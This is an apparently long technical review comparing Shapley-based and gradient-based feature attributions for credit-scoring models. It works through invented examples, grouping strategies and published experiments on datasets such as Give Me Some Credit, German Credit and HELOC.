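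A lender can count late payments in separate columns, with one for those under three months late and another for those over three months. It can also keep one column for all late payments and another for those over three months. Anyone who has one pair of columns can work out the other. Chen and colleagues compare the two for this model:

probability of default = s(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

Here x₁ is the number of shorter delays, x₂ is the number of longer ones, and x₃ is a feature from another group. The baseline is zero and the applicant's values are (0, 40, 20).

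When the columns are treated separately, x₁ gets no credit because it is zero for both the applicant and the baseline. Either of the other two features is enough to make default nearly certain, so whichever switches first gets all the credit. Each switches first in half of the orderings and gets 1/2, so the past-due total is 1/2.

With cumulative columns, the applicant becomes (40, 40, 20) and the log-odds become −10 plus the three values. Any one of the three is now enough, so each gets 1/3. The past-due total rises to 2/3, although the applicant and her score have not changed. Chen and colleagues print the converted record as (20, 20, 20), but this appears to be a misprint, and the totals are the same either way.

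The extra column gives the past-due group another chance to switch first, but this creates an impossible mixture with 40 payments over three months late and no late payments in total. Integrated Gradients never evaluates the model at that mixture, because its straight path stays straight when columns are added to or subtracted from one another. Both times, Integrated Gradients gives the past-due group 0.80 and the group Shapley value is 0.50. Both methods therefore satisfy this axiom, but they assign different importance to the late payments.

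In the example with a ratio, a model predicts company bankruptcy from total assets, retained earnings and sales, with log-odds of −10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃. The company is at (5, 5, 5) and the baseline is again zero. If an analyst replaces retained earnings with their ratio to total assets, the company moves to (5, 1, 5). The combined attribution for assets and earnings then falls from 0.67 to 0.50 under Baseline Shapley and from 0.58 to 0.49 under Integrated Gradients. (Chen and colleagues print 0.66 instead of 0.67, but the value should round up.) The group Shapley value is 0.50 in both versions.

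The ratio is a problem for Integrated Gradients because a straight line in assets and earnings becomes a curve in assets and the ratio. As a result, the version with earnings and the version with the ratio compute gradients at different intermediate records.

In this example, the ratio at a baseline of zero assets and zero earnings is 0/0, which Chen and colleagues set to zero. Giving the baseline company assets of 1 and keeping its earnings and sales at zero fixes this flaw. Baseline Shapley's totals are then 0.66 and 0.51, and those of Integrated Gradients are 0.56 and 0.46, so the failure doesn't depend on the undefined ratio.

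There is some evidence outside these constructed cases that the form of the data affects explanations. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained models on US census data and varied how they recorded age and race. In one example, sorting a person's age into one of 12 ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, even though the model stayed the same. They warn that a lender worried about an age discrimination claim could use this to hide the role of age.

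In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) compared the size of the effect with the random variation between runs of SHAP, using 120 people from an older census dataset and a random forest that predicts income. For 45 to 94 percent of these people, depending on the ranges, the attribution to age changed by a large amount while the predicted class stayed the same. The feature rankings barely changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

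Neither study tests the axioms directly, because replacing an exact age with a range loses information. Patel shows that, for SHAP, this replacement is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a slightly different age. The group Shapley value would not protect against this, because its guarantee covers only versions of the data that contain the same information.

### When a worse record lowers the total

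To illustrate the monotonicity axioms, Chen and colleagues return to the three-feature model and double the applicant's late payments, which changes her feature values from (2, 2, 2) to (4, 2, 2). Her past-due total falls from 1.33 to 1.17 (printed as 1.16) under Baseline Shapley and from 2.00 to 1.50 under Integrated Gradients. They call it "absurd" that an applicant with more past-due payments could get a much smaller past-due total.

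Their derivation shows where the fall comes from. When late payments increase slightly, the summed Baseline Shapley total changes at the rate

(2/3)A + (1/3)B + (1/6)C − (1/6)D

Each letter is the model's slope with respect to late payments, measured at a different record. A is the slope at the applicant's own record. B is the slope when the credit score is at its baseline value, C when both the credit score and the overdue amount are at their baseline values, and D when only the overdue amount is.

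The minus sign in front of D causes the problem. Record D has late payments and a good credit score but nothing overdue. Raising late payments from 2 to 4 moves its default probability from almost 0 to almost 1, while the probabilities for the other three records were already close to 1. The total therefore falls by 1/6.

In the example for the other axiom, debts get older. The log-odds are now −10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃, where x₁ counts payments less than three months late, x₂ counts those more than three months late, and x₃ lowers the risk. An applicant at (3, 3, 2) leaves her three newer debts unpaid until they are more than three months late, which moves her to (0, 6, 2). Her risk rises, but the combined attribution to x₁ and x₂ falls from 1.25 to 1.00 under Baseline Shapley and from 1.80 to 1.50 under Integrated Gradients. Chen and colleagues also found a fall like this for an applicant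 in a fitted credit model.

These falls look less absurd next to the credit score's attribution. The predictions are all close to 1, so by completeness the past-due total must be about 1 plus the size of the credit score's negative attribution. With two late payments, Baseline Shapley gives the credit score −0.33. With four, a good score can no longer offset them even when nothing is overdue, so its attribution shrinks to −0.17 and the past-due total falls with it. The group Shapley value avoids the fall by giving the credit score almost zero in both cases, so it doesn't show that the score could have offset one problem.

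Chen (2023), one of the same researchers, had already argued in *Can I Trust the Explanations?* that this kind of monotonicity (demand monotonicity) may be unnecessary in some cases, because a lender can show the effect of another late payment by using the applicant's own earlier record as the baseline. Only late payments differ between the two records, so any method that satisfies completeness and never credits an unchanged feature gives them the whole increase. Chen also preferred Integrated Gradients to Baseline Shapley for models that treat longer delays as more serious, because it reflects that ordering on average. In the later paper, Chen and coauthors preferred the group Shapley value for such models.

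### How much depends on near-certain predictions

All four counterexamples compare a default probability close to 0 with one close to 1. The same models are additive across groups in log-odds, so on that scale every method gives the same total for any given group.

| Change | Summed Baseline Shapley | Summed Integrated Gradients | Group Shapley value | Log-odds, every method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
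| Separate to cumulative columns | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 80 → 80 |
| Amount to ratio | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 35 → 35 |
| Two late payments to four | 1.33 → 1.17 | 2.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 40 → 60 |
| Three debts grow older | 1.25 → 1.00 | 1.80 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45 → 60 |

All the failures disappear in log-odds. The totals don't depend on how the lender records the facts, and they rise clearly when the payment record worsens.

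On the probability scale, the group Shapley value barely passes the last two tests. It rises from 0.99995 to 0.99998 when late payments double, and by about 0.0000002 when the debts grow older. Under the axioms, the value can't fall, but it doesn't have to rise noticeably, so a method that always gave the past-due group exactly 1 would also pass these two tests. An applicant who saw only the group's total couldn't tell that her record had become worse.

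The late-payment failure is unlikely to affect an ordinary applicant. In a logistic regression, the slope at each record is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the record's probability of default, and this product is at most 1/4. Baseline Shapley's total falls only if D is more than four times A, so p(1 − p) must be below 1/16 at the applicant's own record. Her overdue amount also makes her record riskier than record D, so the total can start to fall only once her probability of default is above 93 percent, when few lenders would still consider her.

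For a logistic regression at low probabilities, a worse payment record also raises the Integrated Gradients total for the past-due features. This total is the group's contribution to the log-odds times the average slope of the logistic curve between the baseline and the applicant. A worse payment record increases both the contribution and the average slope as long as the predicted probabilities for the baseline and the applicant stay below one half.

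Re-recording has a much smaller effect at ordinary probabilities too. Suppose one of the invented applicant's two late payments was 30 to 59 days late and the other 60 to 89, and each adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Under the lender's first model, her probability of default was 21.4 percent, against 3.1 percent for the baseline. With separate columns, Baseline Shapley attributes a total of 8.54 percentage points to late payments. With cumulative columns, it attributes 8.36, which is also the group Shapley value. The difference of less than 0.2 points is far smaller than the jump from 1/2 to 2/3 in the constructed case, where the applicant had 40 seriously late payments. Chen and colleagues capped late-payment counts at four when they prepared Give Me Some Credit, because higher counts were so rare.

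### Failures that remain in log-odds

Changing to log-odds doesn't help if the log-odds contain interactions between groups. The invented lender's second model has one, 0.5 × (late payments) × (utilization). Suppose the baseline borrower owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the applicant owes $4,500 on one with a $5,000 limit. The lender can record the limit with either utilization or the balance, and it groups the two columns either way.

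| Total for the card group, in log-odds | Utilization and limit | Balance and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Baseline Shapley | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Summed Integrated Gradients | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Group Shapley value | 1.05 | 1.05 |

So the ratio failure does occur for an ordinary applicant and a sensible baseline, but it is small. Late payments get between 1.47 and 1.55, so they remain the main reason in every case.

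Sharper interactions can have a larger effect. For example, the model could replace the product with a rule that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of anyone who has at least one late payment and utilization above 0.5. With separate columns for the applicant's two late payments, utilization switches before both of them in only one third of the orders. In the other two thirds, utilization completes the combination and gets the 1.0, so Baseline Shapley gives utilization 0.67 and the two late payments share 0.33. With cumulative columns, the rule depends only on the total number of late payments, so utilization and late payments get 0.50 each.

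| Summed Baseline Shapley, in log-odds | Separate columns | Cumulative columns |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Utilization | 1.37 | 1.20 |

The main reason changes from utilization to late payments even though the applicant and her score stay the same. The group Shapley values are 1.50 and 1.20 in both versions. I think this is the best argument for grouping, because it doesn't depend on extreme probabilities or an odd baseline, and such interactions are common in tree ensembles.

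The same rule can make a worse record count for less. If each late payment added only 0.1 to the log-odds by itself, a second one in a different column would lower the summed total from 0.60 to 0.53, while the group Shapley value would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. The summed total falls only if the second late payment adds less than 0.17 by itself. For the invented lender, where each late payment adds 0.5, the summed total rises from 1.00 to 1.33.

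When a lender records the same facts in different columns, grouping keeps only the group's total the same, and that total depends on which features the lender groups. The Owen values inside the group can still change. In the example with 40 late payments, they are 0 and 0.50 with separate columns and 0.25 each with cumulative ones. If the lender uses Owen values to name individual columns as reasons, its explanation therefore still depends on how it kept its records.

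## Who decides the groups, and does it matter?

The Owen value also depends on which features the lender groups together. In the three-feature case, late payments (a) and the overdue amount (b) formed a group, and the credit score (c) stood alone. A lender could instead pair late payments with the credit score, perhaps because both come from a credit bureau.

| Partition | Late payments (a) | Amount overdue (b) | Credit score (c) |
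|---|---|---|---|
| All separate, or all in one group | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| {a, b} and {c} | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| {a, c} and {b} | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| {b, c} and {a} | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The model treats late payments and the overdue amount alike, and the applicant has a value of 2 for both. Yet with the partition {a, c} and {b}, the overdue amount gets twice as much credit as late payments. The other two features must switch one right after the other, so the overdue amount always switches first or last, and either way it raises the probability of default from 0 to 1. The Owen value allows this difference because it guarantees symmetry only inside a group or between whole groups.

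### When the partition cannot change the Owen values

All the variation in the table comes from the synergy of +2 among the three features. Each switching order gives a synergy to whichever of its features switches last. If only two features are involved, each is last in half of the orders that the Owen value averages, because reversing an order that keeps groups together still keeps them together. The partition therefore does not affect how the Owen value divides a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction where two of the features are grouped, the third feature is last in half of the orders and each grouped feature is last in a quarter.

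The only interaction in the invented lender's second model is between two features, late payments and utilization. In log-odds, every partition gives late payments 1.55 and utilization 1.05, the same as Baseline Shapley. The partition also doesn't change the Owen values for a tree ensemble that adds up log-odds if its trees have only two levels of splits, because the output is then a sum of parts that each use at most two features.

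Deeper trees can have larger interactions. For example, the rule from the previous section adds 1.0 to the log-odds of anyone with at least one late payment and utilization above 0.5. The applicant's two late payments are in separate columns, one for shorter delays and one for longer ones.

| Partition of the three columns | Shorter delay | Longer delay | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.37 |
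| Both delays together | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Shorter delay with utilization | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.45 |

If the lender adds up the two delays, the main reason is late payments in the second row (1.50 against 1.20) and utilization in the third (1.45 against 1.25).

Grouping can change the main reason a lender reports, even when the model has no interactions and every method agrees. Under the invented lender's first model, late payments contributed 1.00, utilization 0.70, income 0.30 and age 0.15. If the lender reports the last three as a single "financial profile", that group contributes 1.15, more than late payments, although no feature's attribution has changed. Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, so a lender needs a reason for its choice.

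### Grouping by meaning

Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic. By their criteria, columns belong together if the lender could reasonably have recorded the same facts another way, such as by counting all late payments instead of only the shorter delays. A ratio belongs with the amounts used to calculate it. Features also belong together if a worse value of any one should raise the group's total.

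The six groups for the Give Me Some Credit dataset put the debt ratio with income, and the number of mortgages with the number of open loans. A lender could group these features differently.

The advice works best for columns that overlap by definition. The clearest case is a field such as housing status, which many models need split into yes-or-no columns for renting, owning and so on. Jullum and colleagues point out that grouping these columns gives an attribution to the original field, which is what the reader wants to know about.

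Elsewhere, people could reasonably disagree about the groups. Jullum and colleagues say there is "no gold standard" for grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction with several partitions. That could help someone checking a model, but a lender that must give a declined applicant one list of reasons still has to choose one partition.

Jullum and colleagues' car insurance example shows how much a broad group can hide. They trained a random forest on 10,302 records to predict whether a customer would make a claim, then explained its predictions using three groups of features: personal information, track record and the car. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted risk the most. They find this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group also contains her income, education, gender and marital status, and its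 total can't show which of these mattered. They acknowledge that grouping can hide individual contributions of interest. An insurer or lender checking for the influence of gender would need to group the features differently.

### What goes wrong when features are near-copies

The main alternative is to group statistically dependent features, regardless of what they mean. Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend this because dependent features cause two problems for explanations of single features.

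One problem is that models with nearly identical predictions can have very different marginal Shapley values. To put their example in credit terms, suppose x₁ and x₂ are late-payment counts from two credit bureaus that almost always match, and x₃ is an unrelated feature. The scores x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ are then almost equal for every borrower. For a borrower whose two counts are both 2 above average, the attributions are:

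| | Score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Score 2x₁ + x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | about 2 and 2 | about 2 and 2 |
| Group Shapley value of {x₁, x₂} | 4 | 4 |

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models with similar predictions on the data must also have similar conditional Shapley values. The typical difference in a feature's attribution, measured as a root mean square over the data, can't exceed the typical difference in predictions. The difference in marginal Shapley values can exceed this limit by any amount when features are strongly dependent.

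It is debatable whether this is a fault in the marginal values. The second score ignores the second bureau, and a marginal explanation correctly shows this. But lenders refit their models regularly, and after a refit an applicant with the same record and nearly the same score could receive different reasons.

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated records with two near-copies and an independent third feature. The outcome depended on only one of the near-copies. They fitted two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and GBM. XGBoost ignored the irrelevant copy, while GBM relied on it heavily. The two models' predictions typically differed by 0.09, but their attributions to the near-copies differed by 0.18 and 0.19. Treating the copies as one group reduced the difference to 0.05. (For the third feature they print 0.49, but this must be 0.049, because completeness rules out so large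 a difference.)

They then trained five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise separating the copies. Each model's predictions were within about 0.07 of the true formula. With no noise, it was impossible to tell from the data which copy mattered, and the attribution to the irrelevant one was off by 0.67, about half the typical size of the outcome. With the most noise, it was off by 0.07. The attribution to the two copies as a group was never off by more than 0.05.

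The other problem is dilution. If a model spreads its weight evenly over six nearly identical features that together contribute 1.2, each gets 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.3. A reader of the ranking would conclude that the unrelated feature matters more, although the information the six share has four times its effect.

### What independent groups guarantee

Marginal and conditional group Shapley values are equal when the groups are statistically independent, because the known groups then carry no information about an absent one. The marginal group values, like the conditional ones, then stay close when two models' predictions are close.

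This guarantee covers the groups' totals. In the example with two credit bureaus, the Owen values within the group are still 2 and 2 for one score and 4 and 0 for the other. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the guarantee to a single feature only if it is alone in its group or the features in its group are independent of each other. But the features were grouped because they depend on each other, so a lender that wants stable reasons has to report the group's total.

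Real groups are rarely fully independent, so the amount of dependence left between them matters. Jullum and colleagues examined a related question by simulating ten features with correlations of 0.87 within groups and 0 to 0.9 between them. They compared conditional group Shapley values with the sums of single-feature values for two models that were additive across groups. Any increase in the correlation between groups widened the gap between the two calculations when there were three groups, but only a strong correlation widened it when there were five smaller groups.

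### Finding the groups by clustering

Miroshnikov and colleagues find dependent features with the maximal information coefficient, which is based on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another, and unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects curved relationships. To calculate the coefficient, they lay grids of different shapes over a scatter plot of two features, compute the mutual information between the rows and columns of each grid, and scale the result so that finer grids have no automatic advantage. The coefficient is the highest scaled value. It ranges from 0 for independent features to 1, and replacing income with its logarithm does not change it.

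The distance between two features is 1 minus this coefficient. The clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen distance gives a partition.

They tested this on seven simulated features in three independent groups. One group contained a number and noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. With a cut at 0.7, the method recovered all three groups. Clustering by correlation with the same cut joined only the number and its half.

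The maximal information coefficient compares only two features at a time, so it can miss a relationship that appears only when several are considered together. A lender would still need to look for ratios and totals by hand.

### A test on credit card data

Miroshnikov and colleagues applied the method to the Taiwanese credit card data from the earlier comparison of regional explanations. They removed sex, marital status and age, which left 20 columns, and trained a boosted tree model. They cut the clustering tree at 0.49, which gave 12 groups. The six monthly bill amounts formed one group, the six payment-status columns formed three pairs of neighboring months, and the remaining eight stayed separate.

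With attributions averaged over clients, the credit limit ranked above each bill amount but below the bills as a group. This fits the dilution account, although a group of six columns also has more chances to accumulate attribution than a group of one. These averages don't show how often an individual client's main reason would change.

The two approaches to grouping can also conflict, as this partition shows. All six payment-status columns describe whether the client paid on time, so Chen and colleagues' advice would group them together by meaning. The clustering splits them into three pairs because statuses several months apart are less closely related. A client with a long run of missed payments could then see three smaller contributions from payment history alongside one large contribution from bills. The guarantee that a worse payment record never lowers the total would apply to each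 pair but not to payment history as a whole.

Grouping by meaning, by contrast, usually leaves groups such as late payments and utilization statistically dependent, because both reflect financial stress. A lender that groups this way therefore still has to choose between marginal and conditional values.

To test stability, Miroshnikov and colleagues trained a second model with similar accuracy and compared the two models' explanations under four partitions, ranging from 14 groups to 6. (They report 15 groups for the first partition, but merging 20 columns six times leaves 14.) The group totals differed less between models than the single-feature attributions did. With six groups, the overall difference in totals was about as small as the difference in predictions. The effect was weaker than in the simulations. They attributed this to weaker dependence and the similarity of the two models.

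A lender can't choose the cut by stability alone. If all 20 columns were in one group, the group's total would equal the gap in scores. That total would be as stable as the predictions, but it would not explain the gap. Miroshnikov and colleagues give no rule for choosing the cut.

### Nested groups

A lender can use more than one cut. Because each merge joins two existing groups, the partitions at different cuts are nested, and the lender can repeat the Owen calculation down the tree. The calculation first divides the total among the largest branches, then among the branches inside them, and so on to single features. At every level, the parts add up to the total above them, so a lender could report 0.9 for payment history and break that figure down by length of delay for an applicant who asks.

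The SHAP library offers this calculation in its partition explainer. By default, SHAP builds the tree by clustering features by correlation, but users can supply their own tree. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* computes values for the same model with a default binary tree, a user-specified tree, and a flat hierarchy, which gives ordinary Shapley values.

A binary tree joins two branches at every step, even if they are barely related. For the three-feature model, it can produce any of the last three rows in the first table but never the first. Which row the lender gets depends on correlations in the background data, regardless of how the model uses the features. Grouping by correlation also missed most of the groups in the seven-feature simulation. A lender that accepts the default is using a partition it hasn't examined, which can matter in practice. *Shapley and Owen values for model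 output explainability*, a case study from AI Factory, the AI unit of the bank BBVA, used the partition explainer on a public dataset with strongly correlated features. It found differences between Shapley and Owen values large enough to affect how people interpret the model.

### Making the calculation affordable

The saving from grouping is large for the 20 credit card columns in 12 groups.

| Method | Coalitions to evaluate |
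|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1,048,576 |
| Owen value | 143,360 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 4,164 |
| Group Shapley value only | 4,096 |

For marginal values, the model has to score each coalition once for every background record. Miroshnikov and colleagues used 500 records, so computing the Shapley value would have taken more than 500 million evaluations.

The analysis of the credit card data used the two-step Shapley value instead of the Owen value. Each feature first gets its Shapley value in a game played only by its own group. The group's members then share equally any difference between the sum of these values and the group's Shapley value. The group totals are the same as with the Owen value, but the division inside a group can differ. When the shorter delay and utilization shared a group, the Owen value gave them 0.75 and 1.45, while the two-step Shapley value gives them 1.00 and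 1.20. So even after choosing the partition, a lender that reports values for single features has to choose how to divide each group's total.

A nested tree can reduce the work further. With a balanced tree, the running time of SHAP's partition explainer grows only with the square of the number of features. If the user limits the number of evaluations, however, the calculation may stop before dividing a group's credit among its members. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook gives this as the reason for preferring another algorithm for tables, which can follow the same tree without leaving credit undivided. With unlimited evaluations, the two algorithms give the same answer.

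Random sampling can also estimate the Owen value. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) repeatedly draw a set of other groups, some members of the feature's own group, and one background record. Each draw gives one marginal contribution, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of background records and no longer doubles with every added feature. Halving the error takes about four times as many draws.

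## How far apart are the methods on real credit data?

Formulas show when explanations can differ, but not how much they differ for actual borrowers. In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues applied Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients and the Owen value to one applicant, using the same model and baseline. Most other experiments on credit data compare one of these methods with a different kind of explanation, or compare explanations of different models.

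### One applicant from Give Me Some Credit

Chen and colleagues trained their model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. The model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 85 percent of the time. They constrained the model so that a longer delay always counts for more than a shorter one. The baseline was zero in every column.

| Group | Feature | Meaning of the zero baseline | Applicant |
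|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 90 or more days late | None | 2 |
| | 60 to 89 days late | None | 2 |
| | 30 to 59 days late | None | 5 |
| Balance | Utilization | 0% | 101% |
| Income | Debt payments as a share of income | 0% | 57% |
| | Monthly income | $50,000 or more | $2,500 to $5,000 |
| Loans | Open loans and credit lines | None | 11 |
| | Mortgages | None | 0 |
| Dependents | Dependents | None | 4 |
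| Age | Age | 0 | 30 |

A larger number in the income row means a lower income and more risk, because Chen and colleagues sorted incomes into six bands and numbered them from five for the lowest to zero for the highest. Their baseline sets both age and income to zero, so it describes a borrower who is zero years old and earns at least $50,000 a month.

All three methods ranked utilization first among the single features. Among the groups, they ranked late payments first, balance second and income third, although the Owen value gave late payments a much larger total than the other two methods did. The main reason the lender gives this applicant therefore depends on whether it reports single features or groups, not on which of the three methods it uses.

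Chen and colleagues then moved one of the applicant's late payments from the 30-to-59-day column to the 60-to-89-day column, which changed her three counts from (2, 2, 5) to (2, 3, 4). This made her record worse, but the total attribution for late payments fell under Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. It did not fall under the Owen value, because the group axioms rule this out.

### Why the late-payment totals differ

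This can happen in a small invented model where the baseline's log-odds are −4. Utilization adds 2, and the three late-payment columns at first add 1, 1 and 4. When a debt grows older, the last column's contribution falls by 1.0 and the middle one's rises by 1.1.

| Late-payment total | Before | After the debt grows older |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, every method | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Probability, summed Baseline Shapley | 0.776 | 0.740 |
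| Probability, summed Integrated Gradients | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Probability, Owen value | 0.863 | 0.869 |

Under the Owen value, utilization switches either before all the late-payment columns or after all of them. The probability of default is then close to 0 or close to 1, so utilization changes it by only about 0.10 and late payments get nearly all the credit. Under Baseline Shapley, utilization can also switch between the late-payment columns, when the probability is near one half and switching it can add more than 0.40. After the debt ages, the three late-payment columns contribute more evenly, so more of these in-between switches happen on the steep part of the curve, and credit shifts from late payments to utilization.

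Integrated Gradients doesn't fall in this invented case, so its fall for the real applicant must have another cause, such as the curved effects that a neural network can learn.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether they explained the probability or the log-odds, but their model's design suggests it was the probability. They used a neural additive model with "groves", which adds the outputs of small networks to get the log-odds. Most of these networks take one feature, and a grove takes several related ones. If the late-payment counts share a grove that contains no features from other groups, every method must give the same late-payment total in log-odds, and that total can't fall when a debt grows older. A lender that explained this model in log-odds would then see neither of the differences that Chen and colleagues report.

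Chen and colleagues capped late-payment counts at four, yet this applicant has five payments that were 30 to 59 days late. If they applied the cap to her, the change moved the model's input from (2, 2, 4) to (2, 3, 4), which adds a late payment instead of making one older. If they did not, they explained a count that never appeared in the training data. The total should not fall in either case.

The test covers one applicant and one change to her record, and the attributions appear only in charts. It shows that the fall can happen in a fitted credit model, but not how often it happens or how the result would change with a baseline that resembles a real borrower.

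### Six methods on the German Credit data

After their interviews, Krishna and colleagues ran experiments on several datasets, including German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. They trained four models on 800 of the applicants and explained the predictions for the other 200.

They compared six methods on logistic regression and a neural network: LIME, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and three simpler gradient methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. Vanilla Gradient is the slope at the applicant's own record, SmoothGrad averages the slopes at nearby records, and Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the other two models, both tree ensembles, they could use only LIME and KernelSHAP.

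The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, a dataset that describes 4,937 criminal defendants using seven features. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit for the top quarter, half and three quarters of the features, and for the full list. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a longer list of features leaves more room for different rankings. Chance alone would produce some of this gap, since two random rankings agree on an average of 14 percent of positions with seven features, as in COMPAS, and 5 percent with 20, as in German Credit.

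Krishna and colleagues show their German Credit results only as shaded heatmaps, so the disagreement is hard to quantify. Sarpong and Commey cite the study for a median rank correlation below 0.5, but that figure does not appear in its text. The models had also learned little, since their accuracy ranged from 69 to 75 percent and calling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70 percent of the time on this dataset.

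The clearest pattern is that the gradient methods split into two pairs. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair.

Most of this split is a difference between questions. The invented lender's first model, which has no interaction, is simple enough to show why.

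| | Slope in log-odds | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Utilization | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| Monthly income (thousands) | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Age | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The slope for income is negative because a higher income lowers the risk, while the attribution is positive because this applicant's income is below the baseline's. Both numbers are correct, but signed rank agreement, the strictest of Krishna and colleagues' scores, is zero here. It counts features that have the same rank and the same sign in both explanations. Late payments and utilization swap ranks, and income and age keep their ranks but change sign.

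With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Gradient × Input for the log-odds of a logistic regression. The strong agreement between the two methods is therefore unsurprising if Krishna and colleagues used a zero baseline, but they do not specify which baseline they used.

They also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in only 7.0 percent. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. These preferences are weak evidence of which explanation describes the model better.

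### Neural networks for home equity loans

In an older case study, Modarres and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a model lenders already trusted, and a small neural network on the HELOC data. Both classified 73 percent of held-out applicants correctly. The researchers treated the features with the regression's seven largest weights as the accepted explanation and checked how many of those features each method found in the network.

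| Method | Top seven features shared with logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 |
| LIME | 2 |

DeepLIFT passes the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's back through the network, layer by layer. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients each used a record on the network's decision boundary as the baseline. LIME has no baseline in this sense.

The dataset has 23 features, so two random lists of seven would share about two. LIME therefore did no better than chance by this measure. However, its explanations were closer on average to the regression's weights than those of the other two methods. Modarres and colleagues attributed this to the skewed distribution of LIME's explanations and considered its failure to find the leading features more important.

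The regression is a doubtful standard because two models with the same accuracy can use the data differently, so a correct explanation of the network could differ from the regression's weights. Modarres and colleagues recognize this problem and ask whether the remaining discrepancies come from interactions that the network learned or from errors in the attributions, but they can't tell which from their experiment.

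*MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a later study of the same data, is more useful for comparing Shapley values with Integrated Gradients. It presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and applies it to a neural network trained on 9,871 HELOC applications. KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, occlusion and Gradient × Input gave sets of explanations with similar overall shapes. Vanilla Gradient differed, and three of its top four features, including the number of recent credit inquiries and the time since the latest one, were missing from the other methods' top four.

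This fits the split that Krishna and colleagues found among gradient methods. But LIME was close to the other methods here and far from them in the 2018 study, even though both studies explained neural networks trained on HELOC data. Even when whole sets of explanations are similar, the methods may give an individual applicant different main reasons.

### SHAP and LIME on 32,581 loan applications

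In a more recent comparison, published in August 2026, Pratama and Tseng explained the combined output of four boosted tree models and a neural network. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three.

With 17 features in the model, two random lists of ten would share about six, so an overlap of eight is only about two more than expected by chance. Pratama and Tseng also compared the order of the eight shared features using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They got 0.43, which means that SHAP and LIME put 20 of the 28 possible pairs of features in the same order and 8 in the opposite order.

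The p-value was 0.18, so rankings with no relationship would fairly often look this similar. With only eight features, though, the test could easily miss a real relationship. The calculation also leaves out the four features that appeared on only one of the two lists, and the methods differed most on those features.

One of those four was LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, which SHAP ranked much lower. This may be partly because the two methods measure different things. Suppose one applicant in ten owns a home outright, and ownership lowers a score by 1. SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so it gives owners −0.9 and everyone else +0.1. These attributions have an average size of 0.18. LIME's coefficient can be close to 1 in size for everyone, because it measures the category's effect without adjusting for how rare the category is.

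*XALIGN* (2026) reports similar partial agreement on the German Credit data. KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP showed consistent patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status. For some other features and ranges of values, their attributions differed in size or even direction. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a disagreement between them would have to come from the output scale, the background data, the treatment of absent features or the sampling.

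### Changing the model instead of the method

A lender could also get a different explanation by keeping the method and replacing the model. The largest study of this, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), covers 24 datasets from 16 fields, including finance. For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression, and kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class. The study compared SHAP explanations between all ten pairs of models on 9,351 such cases, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

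The rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and the logistic regression. The two lists of top three features differed by at least one feature in 76.8 percent of comparisons, but shared no features in only 8.0 percent.

A second experiment added neural networks and more linear models.

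| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10% |
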